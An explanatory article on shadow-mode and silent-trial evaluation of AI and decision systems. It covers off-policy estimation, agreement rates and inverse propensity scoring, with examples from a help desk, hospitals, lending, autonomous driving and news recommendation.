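# Shadow-mode evaluation of AI systems and off-policy estimation: judging actions that were never carried out

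## What is shadow mode, and which outcomes does it leave unobserved?

Shadow mode is a way of testing a decision-making system on live inputs without letting it act. The candidate (the system under test) receives the same inputs as the incumbent (the system or person currently in charge). The incumbent's decision takes effect, while the candidate's is only logged.

Companies use shadow mode before they hand a task to new software, and hospitals use it before they show clinicians the output of a new model. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, list "silent trial", "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" as names for the method in medicine. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such studies from 2015 to 2025, which varied widely in their names for the method and their reasons for using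 it.

Shadow mode is safe because the candidate system's proposals are never carried out, so even a terrible one harms nobody. It also means that nobody sees what those proposals would have led to. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, contrasts this with an A/B test, in which the new system handles a fraction of the users. An A/B test therefore produces outcomes for both systems. After a shadow run, the candidate's performance has to be estimated from data collected while the existing system was acting. Statisticians use the term off-policy evaluation for estimating one decision rule's performance from data collected under another.

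### What the log contains

Each row of a shadow log has four entries: the situation, the action the incumbent took, the outcome that followed, and the action the candidate proposed. A careful operator also records how likely the incumbent was to take the action it took.

The theory needs a few terms, which Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, set out in their usual form. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation, written π(a | x) for action a in situation x. A policy that always does the same thing in the same situation is the special case where one action has probability 1. The reward is a number that scores the outcome. The value of a policy, V(π), is the average reward it would earn if it were in control. (In the literature the incumbent is usually the "logging" or "behaviour" policy, and the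 candidate the "target" or "evaluation" policy.)

Take a help desk that receives 1,000 messages from customers with the same problem. It has two standard replies, A and B. The reward is 1 if the reply solves the problem and 0 if it doesn't. Reply A works 60% of the time and reply B 70% of the time, though nobody at the desk knows this. The incumbent, π₀, picks A with probability 0.9. The candidate, π, prefers B and picks A with probability only 0.2. Their true values are

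V(π₀) = 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.61

V(π) = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.68

So the candidate is better by seven percentage points, and the desk wants to know that before letting the candidate write to customers.

The desk can easily estimate the incumbent's value by counting successes. It should see about 610 in 1,000 cases, but the count might be 595 or 628 for another 1,000 customers. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation. For a success rate p over n cases, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.61 × 0.39/1,000), or about 0.015.

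A more cautious figure than the estimate itself is a lower confidence bound, which here is 0.61 minus 1.645 standard errors, or about 0.585. If the desk repeated this procedure on many fresh batches of customers, the bound would exceed the incumbent's true value only about 5% of the time. The standard error and the bound account only for chance error. Even a tiny standard error doesn't help if the estimate measures the wrong quantity, and a shadow log makes it easy to estimate the incumbent's value but not the candidate's.

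### One outcome per possible action

The standard notation for unobserved outcomes gives each case one outcome for every possible action. A customer's potential outcomes are R(A), the reward that would follow reply A, and R(B), the reward that would follow reply B. The effect of sending B instead of A is R(B) − R(A). If the desk sends A, it sees R(A), and R(B) becomes a counterfactual outcome, which is one that would have followed from an action nobody took.

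Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". We cannot observe both potential outcomes on the same unit, so we cannot observe the effect on that unit. Holland's example is a ten-year-old who spends a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one. We can record the child's test score after only one of the two programmes.

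We can learn what a light switch does by flicking it if we assume that the room is otherwise the same before and after. Holland points out that this inference would fail if the light had been flickering on its own. The assumption also fails for a customer who has already read reply A, so sending B afterwards doesn't reveal what B would have done as the first reply.

Holland describes two ways around the problem. One is to assume, as with the light switch, that a unit stays the same from one trial to the next. The other is to estimate averages across units instead of results for individuals. If some customers get A and others get B, the first group provides information about the average of R(A) and the second about the average of R(B). These estimates depend heavily on how the desk decides who gets which reply, and they require that some customers get B.

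Potential outcomes can be easier to understand as a table with missing entries, which is how *Problem of causal inference*, a textbook section on missing data, presents them. With two possible replies, the help desk's 1,000 customers have 2,000 potential outcomes, and the log contains 1,000 of them. With ten possible replies, it would contain one in ten.

### Three kinds of task

How much the holes matter depends on how the truth comes to light, and tasks differ on this.

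In forecasting tasks, the actual outcome can be observed whatever the candidate model predicts. Rigny, Biggart and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, ran a model for six months at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London. The model used data from a child's first day in hospital to predict either a short stay (one to three days) or a long one (four or more). The hospital stored the predictions for 1,052 admissions and kept them hidden from clinicians, and the researchers then compared them with the actual stays. Accuracy averaged 0.776 (the paper's discussion section gives 0.766), against 0.88 in the earlier test on past patients. The researchers call the two results consistent, which seems generous, since the error rate nearly doubled.

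The silent run could still reveal this because the "action" here is a guess, and the reward is 1 if the guess is right. Once a child goes home after six days, we know the reward for guessing either "long" or "short", so the recorded length of stay gives us every potential outcome in the row. In tasks like this, shadow mode is fully informative about accuracy, and a longer run gives a better estimate.

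Two things can spoil the evaluation, and the first is showing people the forecast. If ward managers plan discharges around a predicted stay, the prediction may change how long the patient stays. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, note that a warning model can look worse when staff act on its warning and the bad event doesn't happen, because the prediction is then recorded as an error.

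The other problem is that the outcome used as the truth can depend on somebody's decision. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model for detecting obstructive hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by a blockage, in infants' ultrasound images. They counted a child as having the condition if the child had surgery, which they acknowledge depends partly on the family's preferences and the surgeon's judgement. A model that correctly flagged a borderline case would be scored as wrong if the surgeon chose to wait.

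Lending belongs to a second kind of task, where the outcome can be observed only after some actions. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026), whose title refers to a statistical device unrelated to shadow mode, analyses 9,780 consumer-credit applications to a German bank. The bank accepted 4,000, and 169 of those borrowers defaulted. There is no repayment record for the other 5,780 applicants. The accepted borrowers can't simply stand in for them, because the bank rejected the people it thought most likely to default. The share of applicants with no recorded outcome can be much larger. The American lender Lending Club received 1,839,397 applications in its 2014 data and funded 223,102, about 12%. Bail decisions leave the same kind of gap. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) gives the example of a detained defendant, who leaves no arrest record that could show whether release would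 have been safe.

Suppose a new credit model ran in shadow mode at such a bank. When the model would have refused a loan that the bank made, the repayment record shows whether refusing would have been wise, but no such record exists for a loan that the bank refused and the model would have made. The shadow run can therefore reveal that the model is too strict but not that it is too lenient, which is the more expensive mistake for a lender. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

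In the third kind of task, the action produces the outcome, as with a drug dose. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* compares a model's recommended insulin doses with the doses clinicians gave, adding up the differences over a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care. Every blood-sugar reading in those records followed a clinician's dose. If the model would have given more, no reading shows what the extra insulin would have done, and no "correct dose" becomes known later to check the recommendation against. The study therefore had to estimate the model's value by off-policy evaluation. The help desk has the same problem, since a customer's reaction to reply A doesn't show how that customer would have reacted to reply B.

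A single system can raise questions of more than one kind. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, ran a model in shadow mode to find tenants who were at risk of homelessness and might need help with the rent. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (2024) reports that the model listed 100 people and that 22 of them used homelessness services within the next year, against about 2% of all those facing eviction in the county. As a forecast, that is easy to check. (There is a small blemish. The existing programme happened to give rental assistance to 12 of the 100, so if the assistance works, the 22 is an underestimate.)

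But the county wants to know whether paying these people's rent would keep them housed. Nobody saw what assistance would have done for the 88 who got none. The researchers planned a randomised trial to find out.

In *Shadow mode deployments*, nlathia describes a similar split at a company whose text classifiers triggered automated answers to customers. Staff checked a sample of the logged decisions by hand and knew within days how often the classifiers were right. They needed an A/B test to find out whether the automated answers would get customers to solve their own problems. In *AI as an intervention*, Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) argue that once a model changes medical decisions, it is an intervention on the patient, and measuring its effect is causal inference. They recommend silent trials and off-policy evaluation as separate forms of evidence.

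### The 740 missing outcomes

In the help desk example, the candidate runs in shadow mode for all 1,000 customers. For each one, it draws a proposal from its own probabilities, independently of what the incumbent sends. Both pick A with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and both pick B with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so they match in about 260 cases. In the other 740 or so, we don't see the outcome of the candidate's proposal. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), another textbook, states the general rule for logged data that we see the reward for an evaluated action only when it matches the logged one.

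| Incumbent sends | Candidate proposes | Expected cases | Outcome of the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 180 | In the log |
| A | B | 720 | Missing |
| B | A | 20 | Missing |
| B | B | 80 | In the log |

The outcomes of the other 740 proposals are missing, and in 720 of those the candidate proposed B but the customer got A. The log therefore has the least information about the changes the candidate would make, which is what the desk most needs to know about. Even if the two systems' random choices lined up as closely as their probabilities allow, they would match in only about 300 cases, so independent sampling doesn't explain the gap.

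Running the shadow test for longer does not fill in the missing outcomes, because the incumbent is still the one writing to customers. With 100,000 customers instead of 1,000, the standard error of the incumbent's success rate falls from 0.015 to 0.0015, so the desk knows V(π₀) almost exactly, but the number of missing outcomes grows from about 740 to about 74,000.

The extra proposals don't help by themselves either, because they provide information about the candidate but not about customers. If the desk had stored the incoming messages, it could have run the candidate on them later and obtained equally good proposals without a shadow run.

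If the incumbent had always sent A, a million rows would give a precise estimate of A's success rate but no information about B's. The log would look the same whether B works 70% of the time or 10%. In the first case, the candidate's value is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.68. In the second, it is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20, far below the incumbent's 0.60.

The help desk can estimate how B would have done because its incumbent sends B to about 100 customers in every 1,000, and about 70 of those replies succeed. The customers are alike and chance decided who got B, so the average of these 100 outcomes can be used to estimate how the customers who got A would have fared with B. This is Holland's second way around the problem. A longer log contains more of these cases and so gives a steadier average, but the information about B still comes from the times the incumbent sent it. The candidate only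 determines how much weight each reply should get.

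## What can a shadow run measure, and what does agreement with the live system prove?

A shadow run can measure anything that depends only on the input and the proposal, but it can't recover the missing outcomes. If the candidate crashes, takes a minute to answer or offers a refund above the company's limit, the help desk can see this without sending anything to a customer.

### Checking the proposals themselves

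Software that works on stored data can fail on live data for practical reasons, such as a blood test result reaching the hospital's database hours after the model had to make its prediction. The review *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* lists what a silent run can test beyond accuracy on past patients: whether the required inputs arrive reliably, whether the amount of missing data changes, and whether delays or the volume of alerts would make the system impractical.

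A shadow run also reveals input drift, when live inputs have come to differ from the ones the developers used. If the true outcomes arrive whatever the model does, the run can also reveal calibration drift, as *TRIAGE* points out. A model is calibrated if, say, 30% of the patients it gives a 30% risk turn out to have the disease, and this can stop being true when the patient population changes.

For systems that choose treatments, *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends also counting how often the model is given "unsupported patients", for whom past data offer little evidence. In the help desk's log, 80% of the candidate's proposals are for a reply that the incumbent sends only 10% of the time, which is a similar warning sign.

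A shadow run with no violations can still miss rare ones, especially if the run is short. Suppose the candidate breaks a company rule in 0.3% of cases. The chance of seeing no violations in 1,000 cases is 0.997^1,000, or about 5%. So 1,000 cases without a violation rule out rates above roughly 0.3% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. At a million messages a year, a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 violations.

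*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) describes a shadow run used to estimate workload. Seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester ran a commercial system in the background on 13,802 chest X-rays requested by family doctors. The system can detect 124 kinds of abnormality, and the hospitals had to choose which ones should move an X-ray up the queue. The shortest of three lists, with 18 abnormalities, would have flagged 10.8% of the X-rays, and the longest, with 41, 37.9%. The hospitals chose a list of 32, which flagged 21.6%. These percentages can be calculated from the system's output alone, without data on outcomes.

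The hospitals also wanted to know how many cancers each list would catch. The shadow run couldn't show this because it lasted two months and the researchers didn't follow the patients afterwards. To estimate it, they used a separate group of 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer, and the chosen list flagged 95.9% of them. But they had left out patients whose original X-ray report mentioned no abnormality, so the estimate doesn't cover cancers that radiologists overlooked.

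They also assumed that 1% of the 13,802 X-rays showed a detectable cancer. On that assumption, about one in 23 flagged X-rays would show one. If the true rate were 0.5%, about one in 45 would.

Even the effect on workload is only partly visible in a shadow run. The hospitals know how many X-rays the system would flag, but nobody has yet worked with the flags. *High Time for Pathology AI* likewise says that silent deployment of software that reads tissue samples cannot directly establish that the software reduces pathologists' workload or reporting time.

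### Agreement

The easiest number to compute from a shadow log is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the candidate proposed what the incumbent did. Medical papers often call it concordance. At the help desk, the agreement rate is a poor guide to whether the candidate is ready, because the candidate agrees with the incumbent only 26% of the time but is seven percentage points better.

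In fact, agreement ranks the possible candidates backwards there:

| Candidate | Agreement with the incumbent | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Always sends A | 90% | 0.60 |
| A second copy of the incumbent | 82% | 0.61 |
| The candidate in the example | 26% | 0.68 |
| Always sends B | 10% | 0.70 |

(The copy draws its replies independently, so it matches the original with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.)

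The ranking is backwards because the incumbent mostly sends the worse reply. If A were the better reply, the same agreement rates would rank the candidates correctly. So the desk can't use agreement to tell whether a candidate would make replies better or worse unless it already knows that the incumbent is usually right.

Agreement does limit how far apart the two values can be. The systems can only earn different rewards in cases where their actions differ, so

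|V(π) − V(π₀)| ≤ (1 − agreement rate) × (largest possible reward − smallest possible reward)

With rewards between 0 and 1, an agreement rate of 99% means that the expected rewards of the shadow and live systems differ by at most 0.01. At 26% agreement, the limit is 0.74, which is too loose to be useful when the true difference is 0.07.

The limit is also no help if a single mistake can be very expensive. For example, the two systems at a bank's help desk might agree on 9,900 out of 10,000 messages, with each well-handled message worth £1 to the bank. The other 100 messages come from customers reporting a stolen card. The incumbent blocks the card, while the candidate proposes a standard reply about card fees, which would cost the bank £500 each time. The incumbent earns £10,000. The candidate would earn £9,900 and lose £50,000, so despite 99% agreement, it would turn a gain of £1 per message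 into a loss of about £4.

If the two systems swapped roles, the agreement rate would still be 99%, but promoting the candidate would make the bank about £50,000 better off. Reading the 100 disagreements might take someone an afternoon and would be far more useful than the agreement rate.

### Averaging the matched cases

The log contains outcomes for the 260 or so cases in which both systems chose the same reply, but averaging them underestimates the candidate's value. About 108 of the 180 customers in the A–A group had their problem solved, and about 56 of the 80 in the B–B group. That makes 164 out of 260, or 0.63, when the candidate's true value is 0.68. The candidate would appear to be two points better than the incumbent instead of seven.

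The matched cases overrepresent reply A. The candidate would send A to 20% of customers, but A makes up 69% of the matched cases. Because the incumbent sends A so often, the two systems match in nine out of ten cases where the candidate proposes A, but in only one out of ten where it proposes B.

A longer run makes this worse in a sense, because the desk becomes more confident in the wrong number. With 260 matched cases, the standard error is about 0.03. With 100,000 customers, the desk would have 26,000 matched cases and a standard error of 0.003.

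If the incumbent had chosen between A and B by flipping a fair coin, half of the proposals of each reply would be matched and the average would be right. Otherwise the desk has to reweight the cases with importance weights.

When customers differ, the matched cases may also be the easy ones. Two systems might agree on every password reset and disagree on most billing disputes. The average over matched cases would then mostly measure how well password resets go.

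### Concordance in a hospital

Many silent trials in medicine report agreement as their main result. *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* (Zoller, Kalz and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of HemaGuide, which uses a large language model to recommend treatments for blood cancers. For one month at Heidelberg University Hospital, HemaGuide processed each patient's documents the day before the tumour board, a meeting of specialists, decided on the treatment. The board didn't see HemaGuide's recommendation. Of 92 consecutive cases, 64 were eligible, and its recommendation matched the board's decision in 53 (82.8%).

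Two haematologists independently scored how closely each recommendation matched the board's. They gave up to four points for the drugs, two for the aim of the treatment, and four for dosing and the risks to that patient. A third reviewer settled disagreements. A total of eight or more counted as concordant, so a recommendation could lose both points for the aim and still count.

The paper's abstract calls the 64 cases "unselected", but the researchers excluded 28 others because they had too little diagnostic information, were mainly demonstrations of images, or had a board recommendation that just followed enrolment in a clinical trial. In live use, HemaGuide would presumably receive such cases too. With those cases included, its agreement rate would have been 58% if it had disagreed with the board on all 28, and 88% if it had agreed on all of them. Chance adds more uncertainty, since the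 standard error for 64 cases is about five percentage points.

A bigger gap is that agreement with the board doesn't show benefit to the patient. HemaGuide and the board could agree and both be wrong, and where they disagreed, no patient outcome showed whether HemaGuide's treatment would have worked better. Zoller and colleagues acknowledge that tumour boards differ from one another and that few data link particular recommendations to patients' long-term outcomes.

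HemaGuide also looks up similar patients among more than 2,000 past decisions from the same hospital, so the researchers built it partly to resemble the Heidelberg board. But it did almost as well on 555 cases from a hospital in Munich, where it agreed with the board 81.8% of the time, so it isn't just copying one board's habits.

Across all the test sets, the most common disagreement was over a different drug regimen that guidelines also allow, which the researchers attribute to normal variation between institutions. That explanation fits the silent trial less well, because it took place at one hospital and only four of its 11 disagreements were of this type. The other seven disagreements deserve more attention than the 82.8% agreement rate.

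HemaGuide's researchers at least published their scoring rule and reasons for exclusion. There are no formal guidelines for running silent trials, and the scoping review mentioned earlier, by Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues, found wide variation in how researchers conducted them and which measures they used. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) quotes Tikhomirov as saying that some trials focused on metrics that weren't clinically useful, while others looked at "the bare minimum" and gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting.

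El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) likewise call this stage of testing "conceptually unsettled" in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*. In practice, a reader can't compare 83% concordance in one trial with 90% in another without checking who did the scoring, what counted as a match and which cases the researchers left out.

### Asking a judge about the disagreements

If nobody can observe the outcome of a rejected proposal, we need another way to estimate whether it was better than the incumbent's action, such as a statistical model, a simulator or a panel of experts, and the result can be no more reliable than that estimate.

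A reward model is fitted to predict the reward for any action in any situation. The help desk could use one to fill in the 740 missing outcomes. If the model correctly predicts success rates of 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B, the desk will get the right value for the candidate, 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.68. But if the model predicts only 0.6 for B, the candidate's estimated value will be 0.60. That is below the incumbent's 0.61, so the desk would keep the worse system.

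The desk can check the prediction for B only against the 100 or so customers who received B. The danger of an error in that prediction is greater if the developers used the same reward model to train the candidate, because the candidate will have learned to choose replies that the model overrates, and the model will score it too highly.

A simulator has to make assumptions about how the world reacts. NAVSIM, a test for driving software, moves the other cars along paths recorded in real traffic, whatever the tested car does. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* that a lane change that narrowly cuts in front of another car can look safe in such a test, because the other car carries on as recorded. On a real road, its driver might brake or swerve.

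Experts can assess things that are hard to simulate, but their level of experience matters. In an earlier test of HemaGuide on 45 complex cases, physicians rated its recommendations for clinical usefulness, compliance with guidelines and other qualities. The raters are "expert hematologists" in the paper's results section but four resident physicians in its methods section, one of them in the first year after graduating. In another part of the study, residents working without HemaGuide matched the tumour board in only about 60% of cases. High ratings from such a panel mostly show that the recommendations convince doctors in training.

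*High Time for Pathology AI* suggests stronger reference standards for diagnoses, such as a consensus of several pathologists, additional laboratory tests or, where available, the patient's later outcome. The outcome depends least on opinion, but it can't be observed for a treatment that nobody gave.

### Situations the candidate never gets into

There is a second gap in a shadow log, besides the missing outcomes. In many tasks, an action affects which situation comes next, and in shadow mode the candidate sees only situations that the incumbent brought about. If the incumbent's reply confuses a customer, the candidate gets the confused follow-up message. It never gets the follow-up to its own reply. (Replaying recorded conversations to a chatbot has the same flaw.)

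Driving is the best-studied example. Suppose a driving system steers slightly too far to the right, so that the car would drift five centimetres a second. In shadow mode a person steers and keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so each second's proposal would put the car only five centimetres off. If the system were in control, the car would be a metre off after 20 seconds unless the system corrected its course. The shadow run can't show whether it would, because the human driver never let the car drift that far.

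Tesla described its use of shadow mode in a letter to California's vehicle regulator covering 2017. According to the letter, which autoevolution's *Tesla hides Autopilot progress from the public raising further questions* reproduces, Tesla compared features under test with both Autopilot, its existing driver-assistance system, and people's actual driving. Automotive Testing Technology International quotes Tesla as writing that hundreds of thousands of customers' cars were running in shadow mode. Tesla tested no cars in autonomous mode on California's public roads in 2017.

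Tesla also wrote that the data show how the features "would perform in real world and real time conditions". That claim is too strong, because a car in shadow mode can't record how a cyclist would have reacted to the software's choice, or where the car would have been a minute later.

When Tesla sought approval for its newer driving system in Europe, it relied on data from cars in which the system was engaged under human supervision, so the evidence covers what happened when the system was driving. Tesla's *Article 39*, a summary of evidence for regulators, reports nearly two billion miles driven this way in 2025, with major collision rates 40–69% lower than those of manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Tesla acknowledges that drivers choose when to engage the system and that the fleet-wide comparisons don't control for weather, traffic density or time of day. It therefore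 calls them observational associations, not causal estimates.

### Open-loop scores and closed-loop driving

Researchers call a test on recorded drives open-loop because the model's output does not affect its later inputs. In a closed-loop test, the model's decisions move the car, usually in a simulator, and the model must respond to the situations that result. A shadow run is also open-loop, so comparisons of the two kinds of test help show how far shadow results can be trusted for driving.

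Doubts about offline evaluation go back at least to 2018, when Codevilla and colleagues noted that offline results for camera-based driving models may not sufficiently explain how well the models actually drive. *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026) summarises their warning.

Wang and colleagues report that in the 2023 nuPlan Challenge, the method with the best open-loop score did poorly in closed-loop driving. They also describe later work by other researchers, who showed that a simple network could match the best open-loop results on nuScenes, a popular collection of recorded drives, using only the car's own speed and acceleration and no view of the road. This can work because human drivers mostly keep doing what they were already doing, so a model that predicts they will continue will usually be close.

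To see whether things had improved, Wang and colleagues collected published results for methods that had been evaluated with both kinds of test. The traditional open-loop score, L2 error, is the distance between the path the model predicts and the path the human took. Lower error should go with better driving, so a good score would have a rank correlation with driving quality close to −1. For seven methods, they report −0.36, which is not statistically significant, and the figures in their own table give −0.14. Seven methods are too few to show that there is no relationship, but a developer who picked the one with the lowest error, UniAD, would have ended up with the second-worst driving score.

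NAVSIM's score did much better. Across eight methods, its rank correlation with closed-loop driving was 0.90. NAVSIM takes the path that a model plans for the next four seconds and checks, among other things, whether the car would cause a collision, leave the drivable area or fail to make progress. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because they use different sets of methods and different versions of the closed-loop score. Still, judging a proposal by whether it is safe and useful, instead of whether it matches what the human did, seems to help a lot.

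Some rankings still changed. A method called SafeDrive came third in NAVSIM but fifth in closed-loop driving, even though it had the best results of the eight for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful, because they also say that the scoring protocol for these eight results counts slow driving separately.

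They also suggest a "snowball effect", which is more plausible, though their data can't confirm it. A car that drives slightly too slowly loses little over four seconds, but over a whole route it may miss a green light, wait through the red and eventually run out of time.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, attributes such disagreements partly to the second gap, since open-loop tests score a model in situations an expert driver got into, while closed-loop tests use situations that the model's own driving leads to. Open-loop tests also often penalise valid alternatives, such as passing an obstacle on the left when the human passed it on the right. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that open-loop tests cannot measure whether a model recovers from its own errors, and recommends treating their scores as auxiliary evidence.

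More difficult recordings may make open-loop scores more informative. *DriveE2E* (2025) compared five models on more varied driving situations than those in nuScenes. AD-MLP came last in both the open-loop and closed-loop tests, but the top model again differed, with VAD best in the open-loop test and UniAD best in closed-loop driving. Even the closed-loop results come from simulators, so good results there still need to be confirmed on a road.

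Comparisons between versions of one system may be more dependable. Wang and colleagues cite work at Waymo, a robotaxi company, on a family of models trained with increasing amounts of data and computing power. Open-loop error and closed-loop failures followed a regular mathematical relationship within the family, but that relationship did not hold across different designs. A shadow run may therefore be a better guide to whether a new version improves on the last one than to whether an unfamiliar system should replace a human driver.

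## How can logged outcomes be used to value a system that never acted?

In the help desk's 260 matched cases, the candidate's estimated success rate was 0.63 instead of its true 0.68, because those cases contained too many A replies and too few B replies. The desk can correct this if it knows how often each system picks each reply.

The live log contains the reply each customer received, whether it solved the problem, and the propensity, which is the probability with which the incumbent chose that reply. The shadow run adds the candidate's probability of choosing the same reply. Dividing the candidate's probability by the incumbent's gives the importance weight of the row:

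w = π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)

A customer who got A has a weight of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.222, and a customer who got B has a weight of 0.8/0.1 = 8. The candidate would send B eight times as often as the incumbent did, so each B outcome counts eight times. To estimate the candidate's value, the desk multiplies each reward by its weight and averages over all n rows:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ wᵢrᵢ

With the expected numbers of customers, the calculation looks like this:

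| Reply sent | Customers | Problems solved | Weight | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 540 | 0.222 | 120 |
| B | 100 | 70 | 8 | 560 |

The weighted successes add up to 680, and dividing by the 1,000 rows gives 0.68, the candidate's true value. This method is usually called inverse propensity scoring, or IPS. It uses all 1,000 rows, including the about 740 in which the candidate proposed a different reply, because it needs only the candidate's probability for the reply the customer got.

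The same rows can also be used to value other candidates. For one that always sends A, the weights are 1.11 and 0, and the estimate is 0.60. For one that always sends B, the weights are 0 and 10, and the estimate is 0.70. These estimates correctly rank the second candidate higher, whereas agreement with the incumbent ranked it lower. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016) point out in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* that an A/B test uses only the data each system collected itself, while one suitable log can be used for many candidates, including ones nobody had thought of when it was collected.

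### Why the estimate is right on average

Suppose a case arrives in situation x, and let μ(x, a) be the average reward that action a would earn there. The incumbent picks action a with probability π₀(a | x), so the expected weighted reward is

E[wr | x] = Σₐ π₀(a | x) × [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] × μ(x, a) = Σₐ π(a | x) μ(x, a)

The incumbent's probabilities cancel, leaving the average reward the candidate would earn in situation x. Averaging that reward over the situations that arise gives V(π).

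Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated logs equals the true value. The estimate from a single log can still be far from that value. If chance had given B to 110 customers instead of 100, with the same success rates, the estimate would have been 0.73.

The proof relies on several assumptions about the log, but not on a model of why customers prefer B. One assumption is support, which means that the incumbent must have some chance of taking every action the candidate might take. If the incumbent never takes an action, the sum leaves out any reward the candidate would have earned from it.

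The recorded propensities must also be right. Suppose the help desk's software records that it picks A with probability 0.8 and B with 0.2, when the true figures are 0.9 and 0.1. The weights become 0.25 and 4, and the expected estimate falls to 0.415, so the better system looks far worse than the incumbent. Averaging the weights can reveal such errors. Over a long log, correct weights average 1 (here 0.9 × 0.222 + 0.1 × 8), while the wrong ones would average 0.625. An average clearly different from 1 shows that something is wrong with the log, though wrong propensities can also produce an average of 1.

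There must also be no confounding, meaning that no factor left out of the analysis influenced both which reply was sent and whether it succeeded. If a human agent had sent B mainly to patient customers and the log didn't record patience, B would look better than it is. This condition holds automatically when software picks the reply at random with known probabilities, as at the help desk.

Even a perfect estimate of how the candidate would have done last week is useful only if next week is similar, and on a news site it can be out of date before anyone acts on it. Agarwal and colleagues trained a system on one day's data to choose stories for Microsoft's MSN homepage. The next day, its click rate was 73% of the rate for a system trained on that day's data, and the day after that it was only 46%.

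Finally, the reply sent in one case must not affect the outcome of another. Suppose reply B asks the customer to phone a technician. The technicians can handle the 100 calls that result from the incumbent's replies, but the candidate would send them 800. B's 70% success rate might fall once customers have to queue, and the log can't show this because it covers only the incumbent's 100 calls.

In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) call this condition the isolation assumption. They studied advertising on Microsoft's search engine Bing, where showing more ads can raise revenue today but teach people to ignore ads later. They recommend tracking other measures alongside revenue, such as human ratings of ad relevance. These can signal such an effect but don't correct the estimate for it.

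### From surveys to news recommendation

The idea comes from survey sampling. In 1952, Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson proposed estimating a population total by dividing each sampled value by the probability of including that person. The textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* sets out the formula. If a survey includes 1 in 10 farmers and 1 in 100 city dwellers, each sampled farmer stands for 10 people and each sampled city dweller for 100. At the help desk, each customer had a 1 in 10 chance of getting B, so each logged B outcome stands for 10 customers. The candidate would send B to 8 of those 10, so the outcome gets a weight of 8. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) credits Horvitz and Thompson when it describes IPS for choosing actions.

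Precup, Sutton and Singh's *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2000) brought the related technique of importance sampling to reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from rewards. Importance sampling estimates an average under one probability distribution from samples drawn under another. They required the system collecting the data to give every action a nonzero probability in every state. This is stricter than support because it applies even to actions the candidate would never take. They studied systems that make sequences of decisions, where the weight for a sequence is the product of the weights for its steps.

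Yahoo used a simpler method that needs no weights. For some visitors to its front page, it picked the main news story uniformly at random from about 20 available articles. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, replayed this log to a candidate one visit at a time. If the candidate picked the article that the visitor had actually seen, they kept the visit and its outcome, and otherwise they skipped it. The candidate's estimated click rate was the average over the visits they kept. (An earlier paper, *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010), had sketched the method.)

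Averaging the matches gives the correct answer here, unlike at the help desk, because Yahoo was equally likely to show each article. With K articles, the candidate's choice matches the logged one with probability 1/K, whichever article it picks and whoever the visitor is. The kept visits are therefore a fair sample of all visits. IPS gives every match the same weight, K, so the weights don't change the average.

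Replay also works for candidates that learn during the evaluation. The candidate updates only after kept visits, and Li and colleagues prove that any sequence of kept visits is as likely as it would have been in live use. The proof assumes that visits are independent and that readers' tastes don't change.

This method needs about K logged visits to get one usable visit. If the log isn't uniformly random, Li and colleagues suggest discarding some of the matches at random, so that a visit is equally likely to be kept whichever action the candidate chooses. The help desk would keep all 80 B–B matches but only one in nine of the 180 A–A matches. That leaves 20 customers who got A and 80 who got B, the same proportions the candidate would choose. About 12 + 56 = 68 of these 100 customers had their problem solved, so the estimate is correct, but it uses only a tenth of the log.

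To test replay, Li and colleagues used about 40 million events from ten days in November 2009. Yahoo had also run a known system live on a separate group of visitors, and the replayed click rates were very close to the live ones on each day. The researchers counted consecutive views of an article as one, because people in the live group often saw the same winning article repeatedly, which may have made them less likely to click.

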